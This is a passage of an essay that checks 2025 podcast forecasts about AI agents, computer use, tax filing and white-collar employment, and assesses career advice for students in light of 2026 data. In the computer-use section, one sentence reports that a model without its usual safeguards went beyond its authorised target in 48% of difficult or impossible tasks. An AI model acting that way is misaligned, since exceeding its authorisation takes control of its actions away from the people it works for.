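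Naam derived his 26.7 hours from a broader index of model ability, not from a METR measurement, and the ratios fell to 33 and 41 when he used the same models on both sides. That weakens the comparison but doesn't change the 12 minutes, which comes from the company's side. A better objection, which Naam lists among the replies he received, is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The work was also research, which is harder to specify than most of what a junior engineer does. Still, if "quite competent, independent work" means succeeding four times out of five on whatever comes up, these figures are far from a couple of hours.

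Judgement seems to be part of the difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, METR's researchers scored AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results roughly fit Douglas's account of training, because he expected progress to be fastest where a program can check the answer.

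The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, a test closer to the work of a drop-in worker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI had promised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, but the result is evidence against the idea that a drop-in worker had arrived by late 2026.

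### Computer use

Douglas had already been too optimistic about computer use once. He told Patel that software agents were about as capable as he had expected a year earlier, but that he had expected agents to be "a little bit better" at operating a computer. He called this a temporary lapse, but was prepared to lengthen his timelines if agents were not even weakly robust by May 2026.

Agents that can use a computer did appear. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, noted that Anthropic had offered a trial version of computer use since 2024, and that in February 2026 the AI company Perplexity built a system that completes tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI made computer use a main selling point of GPT-6 Astra in September. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, "often at superhuman speed". But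 Forlini added that using a computer this way was still not mainstream.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra was therefore almost twice as fast and lost a fifth fewer points. These figures come from the company selling the product, and a score of 72.6% may not mean that the agent finished 72.6% of the tasks.

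These agents probably met the low standard of "weakly robust", so Douglas had no strong reason to lengthen his timelines. "Totally solved" is a much higher standard. OpenAI's examples include an appointment at a motor vehicle office, a circuit board and an entry in an Excel competition. An agent that can do these can very likely book a flight or apply a few effects in Photoshop. But a selection of successful examples doesn't show how often it will make mistakes, such as buying the wrong ticket.

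Douglas answered "absolutely" when asked about expense reports, and the same problem affects that forecast. Filling in the form is well within what OpenAI has demonstrated. A finance department would also need to know how often the agent misreads a receipt or puts it under the wrong heading.

Douglas was more careful about agents that know when to ask for help. Patel gave the example of an agent stopping to check whether he was working at an Airbnb or "just hanging out". Douglas said agents would be able to do this by the end of 2026, but thought it would be "somewhat tricky" for them to do it all the time. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but an agent can stay within its instructions and still guess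 wrongly about something like the Airbnb when it should have asked.

### The tax return

The longest argument about dates in the episode concerned taxes. Patel wanted an agent that would go through every receipt, look in his Amazon account and decide which purchases were business expenses. Douglas said this would happen "if someone at one of the labs cares about it". Patel replied that this was "not a real prediction".

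Bricken thought it was one, because the task was not especially hard and the main job was to "connect all the pipes". An agent would need access to all of Patel's accounts and some form of memory. He also doubted that people would bother to set this up for something they do once a year.

When Patel kept asking about May 2026, Douglas said he didn't think an agent would be able to do the taxes autonomously "with a high degree of trust". He said it would be able to search Patel's email and click through TurboTax, the tax-filing program, but might well miss something. He thought one person at a laboratory could solve the problem in a month.

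Douglas was confident only that models would handle expense receipts by the end of 2026. He thought completing a full tax return would still depend on someone caring enough to train a model to interpret the tax code. Patel was surprised and asked whether models would still be unable to do things without specific training by then. Douglas asked in reply what share of America's tax returns Patel would get wrong himself, and Bricken admitted that he had overpaid his taxes as a graduate student.

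Patel's surprise was reasonable. An agent that needs special training to do taxes is consistent with the no-progress claim, which allows that developers may have to teach a model each task. It fits the forecast of a drop-in worker within two years much less well, since employers expect a new office worker to cope with an unfamiliar form.

In his June essay, Patel made the forecast firmer. He wrote that the two researchers expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user could say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would collect the invoices, ask about doubtful cases and send the return to the tax authority. Patel left out Douglas's condition that a laboratory had to care.

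Patel said he would bet against this and gave even odds for 2028. His version was also more demanding, since the agent had to handle his firm's taxes from start to finish, chase people for missing invoices, and match what a good general manager would get done in a week. He compared computer use in 2025 to GPT-2 and noted that GPT-4 came four years later. The two sides were closer than the essay suggests, because Douglas had not promised a full return in 2026 and Patel did not rule one out.

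OpenAI lists filling in a Form 1040, the main American income tax return, as an example of what Astra can do. Douglas and Bricken had been sure about that part of doing taxes. They and Patel disagreed about the work around the form, such as finding a hotel booking in an inbox and deciding whether the champagne was a business expense. Patel had said he expected "really cool" demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, so this one doesn't count against him.

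### Employment

If AI were already replacing office workers on a large scale, unemployment should be rising faster in the occupations most exposed to it. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, used government data to compare people whose jobs contain many tasks that users have Claude automate with people whose jobs contain few. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* that unemployment had not risen in the first group relative to the second. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of AI from that of a recession or a boom, which would tend to affect both.

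Overall unemployment was also low, at 4.2% in June. HRD America reported 4.0% for November, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month. The rate would have to more than double to reach the 10–20% that Amodei forecast. The forecast runs until 2030, but McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027.

McCrory works for Anthropic and contradicts its chief executive, which makes his finding somewhat more credible, though a company that sells AI also benefits when people worry less about losing their jobs. He attributed the result to AI's uneven abilities. Every job in the US government's catalogue of occupations included at least one task that Claude did not handle. People with more expertise also got better results from Claude and recovered better when it made a mistake, which suggests that it was mostly helping skilled workers.

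McCrory did find, however, that hiring had softened over the previous year for young workers in highly exposed roles. Lichtenberg notes that this agrees with Stanford research that describes such workers as "canaries in the coal mine". Hiring can slow without raising measured unemployment in these roles. A firm that stops recruiting junior analysts dismisses nobody, and a graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst isn't counted as an unemployed analyst. If she takes a job in a shop instead, she isn't unemployed at all. McCrory's comparison could therefore miss much of the harm to people starting their careers.

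Amodei's position changed during 2026. In January he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would concentrate on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Employment would then stay the same only if customers bought ten times as much of the work. By June he was again warning of lasting job losses. McCrory's data fit the May view best so far, but they cover the period before AI could do 90% of most jobs, so they can't show what would happen afterwards.

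These employment figures can't directly test the no-progress claim, because progress did not stop. OpenAI's research vice president told reporters that Astra had needed the company's largest training run "by far", on more than 100,000 chips. Some of that might fit Douglas's version, in which laboratories keep training new models with existing methods. But outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement since May 2025 came from better methods rather than from more data and computing power. To test the claim properly, someone would have to keep the methods of May 2025 fixed, pay for data from one occupation after another, and see how much of the work the resulting models could do by 2030.

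## What did they tell students and young workers to do, and is it sound?

Near the end of the May 2025 interview, Patel asked what students and people early in their careers should do if the forecasts were right. Douglas said to prepare for a range of futures. In most of them, he thought, each person would soon be able to get far more done, and start-ups were already writing much of their code with Claude. He suggested asking what you would do with ten engineers, or a whole company, working for you, and which problems you could solve. He said this would still take technical depth, and told listeners to study biology, computer science and physics. When Patel said this was a lot of topics, Douglas replied that everyone now had "the infinite perfect tutor".

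Douglas cited Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, to explain why people would stay useful. Huang had said that he was surrounded by a hundred thousand general intelligences and was still useful because he told them what to do. Douglas thought this would hold for many people for a fair while, but not forever. The example is less reassuring for beginners, because Huang had spent three decades learning what was worth asking for.

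Bricken's advice was mostly about habits. He told people not to let the effort they had put into old workflows and expertise determine what they tried with AI, and to be "lazier" by working out how an agent could do their tedious tasks. He thought many people underrated the models because they hadn't written a full prompt, given a few examples or connected the right tools. An experienced worker risks little by following this advice, because she can try an agent on a dull task for an hour and judge the result. A beginner often can't judge it, and she would have learned to partly by doing dull tasks herself.

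He had also become annoyed with a talented friend who was interested in AI but had gone into biology. He said that many of his colleagues had come from other fields and that nobody needed permission to apply. But his colleagues are the people Anthropic hired, and he would have met far fewer of those who tried the same move and failed.

Two months earlier, in Patel's *AMA* (2025), a listener had asked the three men what a 17-year-old starting college should study. Douglas gave much the same answer. He expected each person's leverage to grow by a huge factor every year, until someone who now works with one AI assistant manages the equivalent of a company division. He was sure that deep technical knowledge would still matter in four years. He also advised getting close to the frontier of a field, because the problems are obvious from there. Bricken wanted students to learn the fundamentals with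 AI from the start, and distrusted any subject that is mostly memorising facts.

Patel was more sceptical. As a student he had read career advice from places such as 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers, and found it "mostly useless". He preferred trying things, such as blogging on the side for three months. A famous blogger had told Patel about discovering a good new writer roughly once a year, and said the rest of the world discovered the same writer about a week later. Patel took this to mean that good work gets noticed quickly, but it may also mean that very few people break through.

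### Ways into AI research

Patel also asked for an open problem that would impress people. Douglas suggested scaling laws for reinforcement learning, formulas that predict how much a model improves as developers use more computing power for this training. He wanted people to build on a paper by Andy Jones, who had used small versions of the board game Hex to predict results on larger boards. That suits a student, because small experiments need little computing power. The work could also help settle whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new, which the Tsinghua paper had cast doubt on.

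Bricken suggested model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two models, or of one model before and after further training, to find out what changed. He also wanted to know what happens inside a model when a user tricks it into breaking its rules, and whether it uses features that researchers have already identified or something they have missed. He recommended MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a few months of AI safety research, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays outsiders to do similar research with Anthropic staff as mentors.

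Douglas recommended performance engineering, which means making a model run as fast as possible on a particular chip. He thought anyone who wrote an extremely efficient transformer, the standard design for language models, would have a good chance of a job offer. An applicant can measure her program's speed, so she can prove her skill without a prestigious degree.

Unfortunately, reinforcement learning also needs an easily measured result. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, quotes an Anthropic employee on how much AI had helped performance engineers in particular: "it basically overnight changed what we were looking for". That was about 17 months after Douglas gave his tip. The skill may still impress an employer, but an applicant would now have to show what she adds when an agent can do much of the work.

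Both men had a stake in the advice they gave. Bricken told listeners to apply directly to Anthropic and mentioned Goodfire, an interpretability company in which Anthropic had recently invested. Patel joked, "Anything to get your equity up, huh?" Anthropic also gains when more people hand their work to agents. The two men knew firsthand what their employer looked for, so their stake is no reason to reject the tips. But it may have narrowed the list, because nearly every concrete route they named led into AI research.

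### Can a student ignore the worst case?

Douglas said that if AI totally outcompetes people, "it doesn't matter what you do", but in every other future it matters a lot. So a student should plan for those futures.

This is correct if every choice really does pay the same in the worst case. To compare two choices, take the difference between their payoffs in each future, multiply it by the probability of that future, and add up the results. A future with no difference adds nothing, however likely it is. Suppose a student can either train for four more years or start work now, with these made-up payoffs:

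| Future | Train for four years | Start work now |
|---|---|---|
| AI outcompetes everyone | 20 | 20 |
| Jobs survive at every level | 100 | 70 |
| Junior jobs vanish, senior jobs remain | 20 | 60 |

If junior jobs were certain to survive wherever senior ones did, training would be the better choice however likely AI was to outcompete everyone. It would score 60 against 45 for the alternative if that likelihood were 50%, and 28 against 25 if it were 90%.

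The possibility that only junior jobs vanish can reverse the ranking. Someone who starts work now may be senior by the time those jobs vanish, while someone who trains for four years finds nobody hiring juniors. If there is a 50% chance that AI outcompetes everyone and a 25% chance of each of the other futures, starting work scores 42.5 and training scores 40. Douglas was right that choices matter in these futures, but the best choice isn't the same in all of them.

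The assumption that training and starting work pay equally in the worst case is also doubtful. A student may finish her training in debt, while someone who has been working may have savings. Suppose this makes training worth 10 and starting work worth 25 if AI outcompetes everyone. Then even if junior jobs are otherwise safe, training becomes the worse choice once the chance of the worst case is above two in three. The student would therefore have to estimate that chance, which Douglas said she could ignore.

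Earlier in the conversation, Douglas gave a reason to care about savings when he warned that people who owned shares or land before AGI might end up dramatically richer than everyone else. Patel pointed out that shares will be worth something only if legal and financial institutions survive. A government might also tax AI and pay everybody an income, which would make savings matter less. But lenders will probably still expect repayment in any years before that happens, so a cheaper course, or one that lets a student earn while she studies, is a sensible hedge. Still, a student who enjoys four years of physics has gained something even if nobody ever pays her for it.

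Past recessions give some idea of how much a bad start reduces earnings. Fortune (2025) describes a study of people who graduated between 1974 and 2011. Those who started work during a recession earned roughly 10% less in their first year, but most of the gap had closed by seven years after graduation. The loss was smaller for graduates in high-earning subjects such as finance. This is mildly reassuring, but those graduates could wait for a recovery. If AI permanently replaces junior workers, employers won't start hiring them again when the economy picks up.

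### Fewer juniors at Anthropic

By 2026, junior staff held a shrinking share of technical jobs at the two men's own company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, they used employment records, AI-use logs, output measures, surveys, calendars, messaging patterns, interviewers' scorecards and 17 employee interviews. From early 2025 to mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. Their share in non-technical departments stayed at about a quarter.

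Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the company also tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. If these changes happened over the same period, the number of juniors in technical jobs still rose by more than 80%. But new applicants care more about how many juniors are hired than how many are employed. Technical hiring grew, but unless it at least tripled, Anthropic hired fewer junior engineers and researchers than before.

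Meanwhile, the use of agents had grown enormously. In August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and in the research organisation they worked 19. Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that an employee had started, including any helper agents but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week. If employees worked 60, the overall ratio would be four to one. An agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's, so the ratio doesn't show how many people the agents could replace.

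Managers had changed what they looked for. Wilmers and colleagues used software to classify and count the skills mentioned in interviewers' scorecards for thousands of people hired since 2024. Mentions of autonomy and judgement had risen relative to those of technical expertise and the ability to carry out a task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise said in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company wanted more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". In Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its managers, roughly one in three of those running machine-learning teams and one in five in software engineering reported that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

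One company can show that this is possible, but not how common it will be. Wilmers and colleagues call Anthropic a possible leading indicator for the economy, and it has gone further with AI than most firms. But it makes the AI it uses, much of its work is code, and its fame and fast-growing revenue help it attract experienced people whom other firms can't. The share of juniors in its non-technical departments held steady, which is some evidence that AI caused the change, since a general preference for experience would probably have shown up there too. It also suggests that heavy use of AI needn't close off junior jobs. Hochstein notes that people in finance and accounting use agents so heavily that they would need 43 hours a week just to read everything the agents wrote.

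The study supports Douglas's advice to ask what you would do with ten engineers, which is good practice for a job that rewards judgement. It gives less support to his advice on technical depth, which looks less valuable than he suggested, at least as a way of getting hired. But people usually acquire judgement in junior jobs, and Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring juniors it will eventually run out of seniors. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because a junior it has trained can leave for a competitor.

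An AI tutor can teach some of what a junior job teaches, but it may also replace some human teaching. Some Anthropic employees reported fewer chances for mentorship in *Societal Impacts*, the company's account of an earlier study of its staff, and one said junior colleagues came to them with questions less often. Anthropic has tried to protect existing employees, for example by moving them into new roles, but Wilmers and colleagues admit that none of its measures "directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

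### Computer science, plumbing and pay

It seems odd to recommend computer science while expecting AI to automate coding first. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2025 would graduate in 2029, and Douglas thought a drop-in AI worker would very likely exist by then. In March he gave an assurance that technical knowledge would matter in four years, but that period covers little more than her degree.

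Douglas could reply that he wasn't recommending the subject as training for writing code. Someone who directs agents has to pick the problem, divide up the work and notice when a result is wrong, which is easier for someone who understands software. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar point in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, saying that engineers who review AI-written code were busier and more valuable than ever. This is a good reason to study how systems work and fail, but not to choose a course that mainly teaches students to write standard programs, work that firms now give to agents.

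Douglas and Bricken also expected physical work to gain value compared with desk work during the "terrible decade", but neither told anyone to learn a trade. Todd explained that a student who could become a consultant probably shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because office jobs still pay much more. Even if office wages fall while plumbers' wages rise, it could take a long time for the two to cross. Suppose pay for an office job starts at $90,000 and falls by 5% a year, while pay for a trade starts at $60,000 and rises by 3%. They cross after five years, at just under $70,000. If robots catch up after ten years, as Douglas roughly expected, the plumber earns more for five years, and she may have spent some of the first five in training.

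That calculation assumes the graduate gets the office job. If she has a 50% chance of getting it and would otherwise earn nothing, her expected pay in the first year is $45,000, and the trade pays more from the start. Todd accepted that someone already torn between college and a trade now had a stronger reason to choose the trade.

### Routes for people without technical training

Todd's advice is more useful than Douglas's to someone who doesn't want to study science. He suggested looking for work that AI will find hard to automate fully, that makes AI more useful, or that people value because a human does it, such as caregiving. He also suggested asking whether society would want much more of the product if it became cheaper. People might want far more healthcare, for example, but they would still file only one tax return a year. His main example is radiologists. He says they spend only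 about a third of their time analysing images, which AI does well, and that their employment has risen.

Like Douglas, he planned for several futures, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. But he thought people should weigh them differently according to how much influence they already have, so a new graduate and a senior official shouldn't time their efforts the same way. He didn't expect any choice to be permanently safe and recommended moving towards whatever is most valuable at the time. That is harder for someone with debts or children than for a new graduate.

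Todd said 80,000 Hours had surveyed organisations it considered impactful, and many were short of people for management, hiring, accounts, communications and policy. He thought someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI could move into such a role within months by reading the essential material, taking a short course, asking employers what they need, and producing a piece of work to show them. This extends Bricken's remark about not needing permission to a much wider group of people. But hiring and accounts are white-collar work, which Bricken expected AI to automate within five years. Todd, too, was recruiting people to a cause, and he was promoting his new book.

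Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave advice that is harder to reconcile with Bricken's. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to quit the companies that build the most advanced models, while Bricken had invited people to apply to one. A student who agrees with Bengio can still apply to MATS or study model diffing at a university, using models that anyone can download. A student who thinks safety research has to happen where developers build the strongest models will prefer Bricken's advice. Students also have more to lose than the staff Bengio was addressing, who can leave with experience that other employers want, because they might be turning down one of the few junior places left.
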